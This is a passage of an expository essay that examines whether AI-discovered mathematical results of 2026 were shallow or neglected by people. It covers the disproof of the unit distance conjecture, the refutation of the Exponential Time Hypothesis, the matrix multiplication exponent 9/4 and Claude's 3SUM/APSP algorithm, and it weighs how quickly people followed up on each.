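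A list of AI results that people quickly improved leaves out those without a follow-up, and there can be many of them. OpenAI released 712 mathematical papers on 6 October 2026, and two weeks later Fortnow still wrote of simplified and possibly strengthened versions as something to hope for. A missing follow-up doesn't show that a paper in that release is deep, because two weeks is too short for experts to have read most of the papers carefully.

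Companies also choose which results to announce, and this bias favours AI. In July 2026, OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

Some AI results have withstood serious attempts to improve them, including AlphaTensor's 4-by-4 scheme and one of AlphaEvolve's inequality bounds. Others, such as Lin and Li's construction, cannot be improved. The same is true of AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers, if it is limited to the kinds of instruction AlphaDev could use. But FunSearch's bound on cap sets was improved within nine months. In 2004 Yves Edel had shown that cap sets in n dimensions can have at least about 2.2174ⁿ points, and FunSearch raised the base to 2.2202 in December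 2023. Croot and colleagues report that Eric Naslund had reached 2.2208 by August 2024.

In the first set of illustrative numbers, 10 shallow and 40 deep results get no fast follow-up, so a result without one is only 20% likely to be shallow. A lasting record would then be stronger evidence of depth than a quick follow-up is of shallowness. But this holds only if people have tried to beat the record and it could be beaten. Hardly anybody had tried to beat the 2007 sums-and-differences bound, and AlphaTensor's 47 may be impossible to lower.

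## Does the pattern hold when the problem was famous?

The pattern holds for famous problems too, as people followed up three AI results of 2026 within days or weeks. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by a tiny margin, and people soon made the margin far larger. In October, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and lowered the matrix multiplication exponent from about 2.371 to 9/4, and researchers published simpler proofs of both results. Neglect is a poor explanation for the October results, because specialists had spent decades looking for faster algorithms for these problems. But they had mostly tried to prove the unit distance conjecture, and few had seriously tried to refute it.

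### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, but a square grid can give more. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, every point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four lie along its row and column, and the other eight exist because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these into unit distances, which gives about 6n pairs.

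Some distances give more pairs. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, so every inner point has 32 others at distance √1105. By choosing a good distance for each n, Erdős got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the total eventually falls below n^1.001, or n to any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that this holds for every arrangement. The best proved upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

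Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the AI proof and nine individual reactions to it.

### How the counterexample works

Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers a + bi with whole a and b. The AI proof uses larger number systems of the same sort. A number field is what one gets by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions, and its degree is how many fractions it takes to write down one of its numbers. For a + bi, the degree is 2. The construction has four steps:

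1. The whole numbers of a field of degree 2d form a regular grid in 2d dimensions. Project this grid onto the plane in a way that keeps its points distinct.
2. Find many numbers in the field with absolute value exactly 1. Certain primes split there into pairs of mirror-image factors, and one can pick either factor from each pair. The number of possible picks grows exponentially with d. They fall into a limited number of classes, so some class must contain a great many. Dividing one pick by another from the same class, and the result by its own mirror image, gives a number with absolute value 1.
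3. Refine the grid so that it includes these numbers, take all its points in a large box and project them. Adding any number from step 2 to a point then usually leads to another point of the set, exactly one unit away.
4. Let d grow. The set has at most Xᵈ points, and each has on average at least Yᵈ others at unit distance, for some fixed X and Y. If Y is above 1, then Yᵈ is a fixed power of Xᵈ, so the number of pairs reaches n^(1+δ) for a fixed δ above zero.

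For Y to be above 1, the picks must greatly outnumber the classes. That takes fields of ever higher degree in which the chosen primes keep splitting and the number of classes doesn't grow too fast. Mathematicians already had such fields. Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to build infinite towers of fields, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna later showed how to make primes split in them. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes in 2007. According to Alon and colleagues, the proof relies crucially on ideas from all three groups. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in this problem.

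### From an unspecified gain to 0.014

OpenAI's proof shows that some positive δ works but doesn't give its value. The value 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ comes from the shorter proof by Alon and colleagues, who wanted simplicity and stopped as soon as δ was positive. Their construction uses powers of a single prime, 101, with the power set to the smallest value that works, about 7.6 × 10¹⁷. By their formula, doubling the power raises δ to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, 4 × 10¹⁷ times larger. A huge increase in δ can therefore take almost no work.

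The improvement to 0.014 took more thought. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, kept the strategy of the AI proof but sharpened every step, and reached δ = 0.014114. The main changes were these:

| Part of the proof | OpenAI's version | Sawin's version |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | The whole numbers of the field | Any ideal of the field, which gives more grids to choose from |
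| Primes | Only primes that split completely in an auxiliary field, usually very large ones | 22 primes from 2 to 179 |
| Use of each prime | Once | To a power between 6 and 50 |
| Number of classes | The full class number, with a general estimate | The smaller relative class number, with a sharper estimate by Louboutin |

Sawin thinks the restriction on primes probably weakened the original proof's result considerably. One way to measure the effect of the changes is to count the points needed for n^δ to reach 2, ignoring constant factors. With δ = 0.014114, it takes about 2 × 10²¹ points. With δ = 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, the number of points has nearly 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

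As with Zhang's theorem on prime gaps, the first proof left plenty of room for improvement. Sawin's paper is about as long as OpenAI's, and Sawin considers its result far from optimised. Other people soon looked for better parameters. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a question about the exponent that Mixon posted on MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians, on 21 May, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Naslund replied two days later, and Cordella released an optimised construction with a wider range of primes on 6 June.

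Sawin proved that no choice of parameters (fields, primes and powers) can raise the exponent above 1.243 with this form of the argument. If the true exponent is the upper limit of 4/3, reaching it would need a different construction.

Sawin's paper appeared within a week of the announcement, but the work took longer than that suggests. OpenAI had asked a group of outside mathematicians, including Sawin and Daniel Litt, to check the proof, and Litt spent the following weekend on possible improvements. The work could therefore begin before the public knew of the result.

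### Why had nobody found the counterexample?

The nine mathematicians broadly agree that the result is impressive, but they differ on how hard it was to find. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if a group with their expertise had looked for a counterexample a month earlier, it could have found one in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the AI's. But she sees no particular reason why anyone would have assembled such a group or why its members would have agreed to take part.

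Timothy Gowers proposes a way to make the question more precise. One could measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. In a rough version, the difficulty is 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits (yes-or-no choices) and t is the time the expert then needs. For the unit distance proof, Gowers suggests three hints:

- Look for a counterexample.
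- Generalise the best known construction.
- Try number fields of increasing degree, with primes of bounded size.

Sawin, who supplied the last hint, thought the rest would probably still not be an exercise, even with that hint. Gowers guesses that the full series of hints would be fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's theorem on the related problem of distinct distances. He was relieved to learn that the model had refuted the conjecture rather than proved it, because a proof would apparently have needed a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

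The first hint, that the conjecture was false, is a single bit, but it was more informative than that because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Thomas Bloom thinks people probably put most of their effort into trying to prove it. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) is one example. It describes an unfinished attempt, mostly from 2015 to 2021, to lower the upper bound of n^(4/3), and was published a week after the announcement because of the new "upsurge in interest". By contrast, Arul Shankar notes that most of the model's recorded reasoning was aimed at building a counterexample.

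The experts Wood imagines have been asked for a counterexample, so they already have the first hint. Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests that adding the second, to use number fields, may not be enough. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields, without success. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but this seemed "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Any fixed field only gives Erdős's bound again, so trying a few gives no sign that fields of larger degree will help. Tsimerman's attempt was too brief to prove Wood wrong, but it shows that an expert could start in the right direction and stop.

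Litt's explanation is close to the neglect reading. People can miss a short solution to a well-known problem because they are attached to a wrong belief, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. Both applied here. The problem was famous, but people had neglected the search for a counterexample, particularly those who knew the relevant number theory. The AI could therefore have found the counterexample long before people otherwise would have, even if a suitable team needed only weeks.

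### What refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis means

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. For example, the conditions "x or y or z" and "not x, or not y, or z" each rule out a different one of the eight possible settings, so six settings satisfy both. With n variables, trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps.

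In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed ETH, the hypothesis that there is a number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. To refute it, the exponent has to grow more slowly than n. An algorithm with 2^(n/1000) steps would have been sensational, but it would not have refuted ETH, because its exponent still grows in proportion to n.

OpenAI's algorithm achieves this. Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

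2^O(n log log n / √log n),

multiplied by a fixed power of the formula's size. The O hides a constant. If that constant were 1, the exponent would be 0.75n for 2⁶⁴ variables, 0.31n for 2¹⁰²⁴ and 0.06n for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The fraction shrinks very slowly, but it does go to zero, and the refutation needs nothing more. The algorithm also works when each condition involves any fixed number of variables. It counts the solutions, so it does more than ETH requires, since anyone who has the count knows whether it is zero.

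Szeider used OpenAI's parameters to work out how large a formula must be before the algorithm does more than try every setting of the variables. The version in the main text searches exhaustively on any formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A second version, which attains the stated running time, does so on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. ETH is a claim about what happens as the number of variables grows without limit, so a proof about it doesn't need to keep these thresholds low.

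An internal Claude model found a refutation separately. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. The model found it without human input, producing 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words) in the process. The paper's 92 references include three works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which suggests some of its ideas came from well outside the usual literature on 3-SAT.

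Two models reached the same conclusion at about the same time, so the result was probably within reach of the best AI systems of autumn 2026 rather than a single lucky find. If OpenAI's model had failed, the other would still have refuted ETH within days. One company therefore had at most a small lead over another, but AI may still have been far ahead of people. Specialists had worked for decades on faster algorithms for 3-SAT, and a fast enough one would have refuted ETH, but they evidently did not expect to find it. William Gasarch, Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi had just published a book on lower bounds, many of which rest on hypotheses like ETH, and Fortnow calls the book badly timed.

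### Simpler refutations within two days

By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof. Fortnow praises both for aiming at simplicity instead of the best running time, and recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. Giving up some speed for a simpler argument was sensible, because any exponent that grows more slowly than n refutes ETH.

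About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. In a statement quoted by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they say that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore possible constructions and work out proof sketches, and that the main ideas were their own. Their paper is good evidence that a short proof exists, but little evidence of how fast people could have produced one without AI.

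Other researchers applied the method to new problems before most people had understood it. In *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, Rousseau (2026) turns factoring a number N into counting its divisors that begin with given binary digits, then applies the counting method behind the refutations. The best previous method that uses no randomness and no unproved assumption took about N^(1/5) steps, while Rousseau's takes fewer than any fixed power of N. Rousseau wrote the note less than 24 hours after the refutations appeared, and says that no readable explanation of them existed yet. The accompanying formal proof runs to about 35,000 lines, so an AI system almost certainly wrote much of it. Such a fast follow-up shows how easily people and machines can reuse a finished result.

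The refutation could still be strengthened a great deal. OpenAI's exponent is n divided by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Brunner and colleagues still consider it plausible that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. They proved this weaker hypothesis equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. An algorithm that refuted it would be a far greater improvement than anything that followed in the first month. Computational Complexity also points out that the refutation gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

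### Decades of work on the same exponent

Matrix multiplication is the hardest case to explain by neglect, because the record was a single number that everyone in the field knew. Coppersmith and Winograd set it at 2.3755 in the late 1980s. People then lowered it by only about 0.0043, reaching 2.371177 in August 2026. A team that included Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams made the last of these improvements using AlphaEvolve. OpenAI's model then lowered the record by another 0.121, about 28 times as much as all the improvements since Coppersmith and Winograd combined.

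The first follow-up came from OpenAI itself. A preprint dated 24 September gave an exponent below 2.258, and one dated 2 October gave 9/4, or 2.25. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the second as a 13-page argument that proves a fast algorithm exists without constructing one. It also notes that the older method discards most partial results to stop them from interfering with one another, while OpenAI's argument keeps them all. Keeping them adds only a factor of five, which does not change the exponent.

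The basic idea is to get matrix multiplication out of polynomial multiplication, which is cheap. Two polynomials with p coefficients each can be multiplied with 2p − 1 multiplications of numbers. The final step in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026), another short proof of the bound, shows where 9/4 comes from:

- Value an n-by-n matrix product at n³, the number of multiplications in the textbook method. Since about n^ω multiplications produce something worth n³, R multiplications can produce at most R^(3/ω).
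- With many copies combined, the polynomial product is worth at least p^(4/3) in matrix multiplication. Proving this is the hard part.
- Therefore p^(4/3) ≤ (2p − 1)^(3/ω). For large p, this is possible only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) states the same goal in terms of 2-by-2 matrices. In a theory that Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s, a family of measures assigns a size to every multiplication task. If each measure gives 2-by-2 matrix multiplication a size of at most 2^(9/4), or about 4.76, then ω is at most 9/4. For comparison, Strassen's 1969 scheme for 2-by-2 matrices uses seven multiplications.

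### An elementary proof of 9/4

*Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the result and supplied the missing algorithm on 27 October. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit construction from first principles.

A very small case shows the trick behind Pass's construction. Suppose one wants to multiply a number A by four numbers, P₁, P₂, P₃ and Q. Form two polynomials in z:

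E₁ = P₁ + z(Q − P₂) and E₂ = P₂ − zP₃.

Multiply each by A, then add z times the second product to the first. The terms with P₂ cancel, which leaves

AE₁ + zAE₂ = AP₁ + zAQ − z²AP₃.

This gives AP₁, AQ and AP₃ directly. The z term of AE₁ is A(Q − P₂), so subtracting it from AQ gives AP₂. Two polynomial products have therefore yielded four results. The cancellation leaves an empty place in the sum, which the construction uses to hold AQ.

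This small case saves nothing, because each polynomial product takes two ordinary multiplications, or four in all. The saving comes from using longer polynomials and repeating the trick. In general, c polynomial products give c + 2 results, and each encoded polynomial has only one extra coefficient. For longer polynomials, the empty place can hold only the middle part of the extra product, and some unwanted terms appear elsewhere. A technique that Dario Bini published in 1980 removes these terms.

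With suitable lengths, the number of results rises by a factor of 1 + 2/c while the polynomials grow by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and along all three dimensions of a matrix product. This gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10, the formula gives 2.367, which beats every record from before September 2026. For c = 100, it gives 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The resulting algorithm has no practical use because the constants in its running time are enormous.

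Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, calls Pass's proof independent. It is certainly different from OpenAI's, but Pass began with a lemma from OpenAI's paper, which gets three products from one, and generalised it. Pass also used OpenAI's Codex extensively to study that paper and try out constructions, although the main ideas were Pass's own. An AI system called Aristotle then formalised Pass's proof in about 3,600 lines. The formalisation of OpenAI's proof has about 20,700 lines, including a good deal of general-purpose material.

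Other follow-ups made the theorem more general. OpenAI had proved the October bound for complex numbers. On 9 November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extended it to every field, meaning any number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. This includes arithmetic modulo 2, in which AlphaTensor set its records. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* notes that, with care, the argument even works with only whole-number coefficients.

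### No lower exponent to find

None of these follow-ups got below 9/4. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field, so none could have. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2.

Maier outlines the 111-page argument. If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, where each node reads at most three bits. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, and repeated shrinking would take them below it. Maier says that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had already shown that OpenAI's type of argument could not go below 9/4; the November theorem rules out every other type.

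By the theorem, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 5-by-5 matrices that bound is only 19, while the best known scheme uses 93, so the theorem leaves room for people to improve schemes for small matrices. For large matrices, they can improve only the constants and the proofs.

People obtained a vastly better number for the unit distance problem within a week, but no better number for matrix multiplication. The difference arises because the first value of δ was far from optimal, while the October exponent was already optimal. Judging the two AI results by whether people beat them would rank the matrix multiplication result much higher, even though an optimal result can be easy to find and one far from optimal can be hard to find.

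### What does a simpler proof reveal?

The main follow-ups to the three results divide as follows. For matrix multiplication, the delay runs from the date on OpenAI's October preprint.

| AI result | Follow-up | Kind | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Alon and colleagues | Simplification | Within a week |
| Unit distances | Sawin | Strengthening: δ of 0.014 | Within a week |
| ETH | O'Donnell; Kintali | Simplification | 2 days |
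| ETH | Mazor and Pass | Simplification | About a month |
| Exponent 9/4 | Shpilka | Explanation, with an explicit algorithm | 25 days |
| Exponent 9/4 | Pass | Simplification, with an explicit algorithm | 28 days |
| Exponent 9/4 | Doğan and colleagues | Strengthening: every field | 38 days |

Later work can strengthen a result, which shows how much the original left undone, or simplify its proof, which shows how much of the original argument was unnecessary. The AI's unit distance proof, for instance, used a type of tower based on the prime 3. Victor Wang suggested the type based on 2, which is slightly simpler, and nobody is sure why the model didn't use it. The model also balanced the number of splitting primes against the size of the field more carefully than the proof needed. These are signs of an unpolished proof, but many first proofs by people are unpolished in the same way.

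Mazor and Pass's paper shows that refuting ETH does not need a long argument or advanced tools. Pass's other proof shows the same for the exponent 9/4, and its main tools, such as interpolation and Bini's technique, date from 1980 or earlier. Both results are therefore more elementary than they looked when they were released. If "shallow" meant only that a result follows from familiar ideas, this would support calling them shallow.

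A simpler proof is weak evidence of how hard the result was to find. In Gowers's rough formula, 2ᵏ + t, it mainly reduces t, the time an expert needs once given the hints. The search for those k bits of hints is represented by 2ᵏ, which already exceeds a million when k is 20. Anyone who reads the first proof gets all the hints at once, including the most valuable one, that the theorem is true. The 14 million tokens Claude used to find a refutation therefore aren't comparable to the 18 pages of Mazor and Pass's version, which followed a month of tidying.

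Hardly anyone was looking for a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, whereas many people were looking for a lower exponent for matrix multiplication and would have welcomed any route to one. A defender of the neglect reading can still reply that specialists in matrix multiplication had nearly all been refining one method, so the route through polynomials was as neglected as the search for a counterexample. The records since the late 1980s did come from a single line of work. But if a problem counts as neglected whenever nobody has thought of the right approach, every discovery solves a neglected problem, and calling it neglected no longer suggests that it was easy.

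## Would people soon have found the same algorithm?

By March 2023, people had the main idea behind Claude's algorithm for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, but they had set it aside by the time Claude arrived at the same approach in 2026. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, one of the two people who had tried it, later gave the old notes to two public AI models, and each reached the key steps in about an hour. Her experiment is the most direct evidence for the compression reading in any of these cases. It is good evidence that people with AI tools could have finished the work quickly, but much weaker evidence that people would soon have done so alone.

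### Two textbook problems

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −5, 1, 2, 4, 9 does, because −5 + 1 + 4 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number and looks for two others that cancel it. For −5, the pair must add up to 5, so the method starts from the two ends of the remaining list. Since 1 + 9 is too large, it moves down from 9 to 4, and 1 + 4 is right. Each number takes one pass through the list, so the method takes about n² steps.

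All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two places in a network. If the road from A to B is 4 km long, the road from B to C is 3 km and the direct road from A to C is 9 km, the shortest route from A to C goes through B and is 7 km long. The textbook method checks every pair of places against every possible stop between them, which takes about n³ steps for n places.

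Decades of work had improved on these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Theorists therefore adopted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, under which no algorithm can get the exponents below 2 and 3, respectively. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a text that William Gasarch wrote about two years earlier but never posted. The text describes both hypotheses as widely believed, mainly because many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. In February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, including Vassilevska Williams, still called the 3SUM hypothesis a "long-standing barrier".

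Claude's algorithm, in the version that Alman and Vassilevska Williams published in October, solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. The saving for 3SUM is a factor of n^0.0008, which is about 1.017 when n is one billion. The new algorithm would therefore save less than 2% of the steps if its constants were as small as the textbook method's, but they are enormous. Even with equal constants, halving the work would take a list of about 2 × 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The older improvements saved powers of log n, and a single factor of log₂ n is about 30 at one billion. The new factor overtakes log₂ n only when n has about 5,300 digits, but the hypotheses are about what happens as n grows without limit.

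### From shortest routes to a thin matrix product

The algorithm reaches both problems through reductions, which are ways of turning one problem into another:

1. Turn 3SUM or APSP into a problem called Exact Triangle. Given a network with a number on every link, it asks whether three points are all linked to one another by numbers that add up to zero. For example, a route of length 7 from a to b through c forms such a triangle if the link between a and b carries the number −7.
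2. Get rid of the numbers by hashing, which here means replacing each one with its remainder after division by a prime. This leaves networks with two large groups of points and a small middle group. For a given list of pairs, each with one point from either large group, the task is to decide which pairs have a common neighbour in the middle group. Theorists call this a sparse triangle problem, because each common neighbour completes a triangle and the list contains only a small share of all possible pairs.
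3. Write the links as two matrices. If a has links to the first and third points of the middle group, its row is (1, 0, 1). If b has links to the first and second, its column is (1, 1, 0). Multiplying the row by the column gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so a and b have one common neighbour.

The remaining task is to compute certain entries of a thin matrix product, that is, the product of an N-by-D matrix and a D-by-N matrix with D far smaller than N. Suppose N²/√D entries are needed. Computing them one at a time takes D multiplications each, or N²√D in all, while the fastest known methods for the whole product take slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 if D is at most N^(1/18). With N = 10¹⁸ and D = 10, about a third of the entries are needed. Ignoring constant factors, computing them one at a time takes 3.2 × N² steps, and the new algorithm takes 0.87 × N².

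People had worked out most of these reductions years earlier to show that Exact Triangle was hard. The same reductions turn a fast algorithm for Exact Triangle into fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. Exact Triangle takes about n^2.9983 steps, a saving of 0.0017 from an exponent of 3. The reduction from 3SUM keeps half of that saving and the one from APSP keeps a third, which gives exponents of about 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

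According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, many specialists had come to regard the sparse triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Fast matrix multiplication computes every entry of a product, so it seemed useless to someone who wanted only some of them.

Claude's algorithm gets round this by looking inside a method of matrix multiplication and skipping the work that no wanted entry needs. This saves much only if the wanted entries have most of their work in common. A small identity shows how that can happen:

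(x₁ + p)(y₁ + q) + x₁(y₂ − q) + (x₂ − p)y₁ + x₂y₂ − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = pq.

The x's and y's all cancel, so any choice of them still gives pq. With a clever choice, the first four products also help compute other entries, and only the last is private to this one. The algorithm relies on Schönhage's identity, a larger version with ten products, nine of which can be shared. Coppersmith's method applies the identity repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. In Karingula and Lovett's simplified proof, each entry is the sum of six shared products minus one private product. With the smallest setting the proof allows, each shared product is used in 81 entries.

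### What people changed before and after publication

Anthropic's internal model was meant to improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a relative of Exact Triangle being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session produced 16 million tokens, or roughly 12 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 20 working weeks to read them.

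Anthropic sent the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. They replaced the parts of Claude's proof that reinvented earlier work with citations, and dropped algebraic language that the argument did not need. They also removed the algorithm's reliance on random choices and strengthened the central result, so that after some preparation the algorithm can answer requests for single entries without knowing the requests in advance. The core of the algorithm stayed essentially as Claude had found it. The two researchers did not aim for the best possible exponents, and left out slightly better ones that needed more complicated algorithms.

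Others soon lowered the exponent for 3SUM. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a claim of 1.995782 on 10 October, five days after publication, and a Lean-checked version with 1.962 on 11 October. Ignoring constants, an exponent of 1.962 saves a factor of about 2.2 over an exponent of 2 when the input size is one billion. But Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) note in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* that AI generated the Lean-checked solution, which a user called coldzy17 posted on the site. The improvement is therefore little evidence of how fast people work.

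### The notes from March 2023

Vassilevska Williams was angry with herself when she first read Claude's proof, because she recognised the approach. In 2019, Jan van den Brand, Danupon Nanongkai and Thatchaphol Saranurak had proposed conjectures about multiplying a matrix by a vector with the help of a hint. In the simplest one, a program holds a matrix and receives a batch of vectors, and later receives the index of the vector it has to multiply. It can multiply the whole batch at once, or wait and multiply only the vector it needs. The conjecture was that no algorithm is much faster than both of these methods.

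She was convinced that the conjectures were false and thought of a way to refute them, which required a suitable identity for matrix multiplication. She tried it on the identities that Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had used for their famous algorithm, and it failed. She kept describing the approach to her students. One of them, Shyan Akmal, tried it on a few more identities in 2022 and 2023, also without success, and wrote up his attempts. Nobody had touched his notes since March 2023.

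After the refutation, she tested how far those notes had been from a proof. She used two public Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and told them not to search the internet. In her first prompt, she supplied Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's 1982 paper and the 2019 paper with the conjectures. She asked the model to refute the conjectures by applying the approach in the notes to one of the two constructions in Coppersmith's paper. In her second prompt, she asked whether the same approach would speed up the sparse triangle problem. Known reductions lead from such a speedup to the conclusion about 3SUM and APSP, but she also asked for that conclusion in a third prompt.

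| Task | Material supplied | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refute the 2019 conjectures | Notes, Coppersmith's paper, conjectures | 19 min 44 s | 27 min 1 s |
| Speed up the sparse triangle problem | The same | 30 min 44 s | About 45 min |
| Draw the conclusion for 3SUM and APSP | The same, with a paper on reductions | About 10 min | About 10 min |
| Refute the 2019 conjectures without the notes | Coppersmith's paper, conjectures | Failed three times | Failed three times |

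She ran the first three tasks once on each model. Both models doubted their own conclusion on the third task because it contradicted what the field believed. In one of the runs without the notes, Fable 5.1 reported that it had tried for a long time and did not think this route led to a refutation.

She concluded from this that the internal model had been unnecessary. She estimates that she and Akmal were about one hour of Claude's time away from the result, and thinks others may have been nearly as close. In her view, Claude could find the algorithm only because of the ideas researchers in the field had built up.

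The notes almost certainly helped. On the first task, two of the eight runs succeeded, and both had the notes. If the notes had made no difference, the chance of the two successes falling on exactly those runs would have been 1 in 28.

Whether the internal model was necessary depends on access to Akmal's notes. They were unpublished, so the internal model presumably worked without them, and nobody had told it which paper to use or that there was anything to refute. The public models failed without the notes even when they were given both pieces of information. Nearly everybody lacked the notes and would have needed a stronger model or a longer search. The comparison doesn't show which, because the internal model's session was probably far longer than any of the public models' failed runs.

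### How much did hindsight help?

Vassilevska Williams knew the answer when she wrote her prompts. In 2023, she and Akmal did not know which identity would work, and they had already tried several that didn't. Her prompt named Coppersmith's paper, which contained the right one. She points out that the paper was well known and that earlier work on APSP had used it. But the fastest previous APSP algorithm relied on the first of the paper's two algorithms, while the refutation builds on the second. Specialists could therefore know the paper well and still have no particular reason to try the second algorithm.

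Her experiment did not include a run that matched their position in 2023, in which the model would get the notes and a stack of papers on matrix multiplication but not be told which paper to use. Suppose 32 constructions had looked equally promising. Naming the right one would then give five bits of hints, in Timothy Gowers's measure of difficulty, and shorten the search by a factor of up to 32. A public model that takes half an hour per construction could still try all 32 in 16 hours. Two people with other work to do, who had got through only a handful in several years, might have needed many more years. Hindsight therefore weakens her case far more if she is claiming that people alone would soon have found the algorithm than if she is claiming that people with AI would have.

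The instruction to refute the conjectures revealed less, because she had believed for years that they were false and would have asked for a refutation anyway. The step from there to 3SUM was in principle open to anyone, since specialists had known since 2010 that a fast algorithm for this kind of triangle problem would give one for 3SUM. Yet Kirkpatrick and colleagues still treated the 3SUM hypothesis as a barrier in their paper, when the notes were almost three years old. And when the models' output expressed doubt about its own conclusion, she already knew that the conclusion was correct. A researcher who got the same output a year earlier might well have taken it for another confidently stated mistake by an AI system.

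Knowing the outcome could also have affected her memory of how close the approach was, as it would anyone's. The notes are better evidence because Akmal wrote them before there was an answer.

### Having the idea and finishing the proof

It is well established that people had the idea, but the three and a half years after March 2023 in which nobody completed the proof are evidence that they would not have finished it soon. If there had been a 50% chance each year of somebody completing it, the probability of such a long gap would have been only about 9%. With a 10% chance each year, it would have been about 69%. The gap therefore fits an expected wait of several years better than one of a few months, assuming people kept working as they had.

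However, the way people worked was already changing. Neither Vassilevska Williams nor Akmal had been using language models for research, but Vassilevska Williams had recently started, after some colleagues published an account of a proof they got from ChatGPT. If Anthropic's internal model had never found the algorithm, she might have given the old notes to a public model within months to see what it would produce. If so, the internal model had only a short lead over specialists with public AI tools. AI's lead over people without such tools was probably much longer, because no model could find the algorithm in an hour when the notes were written.

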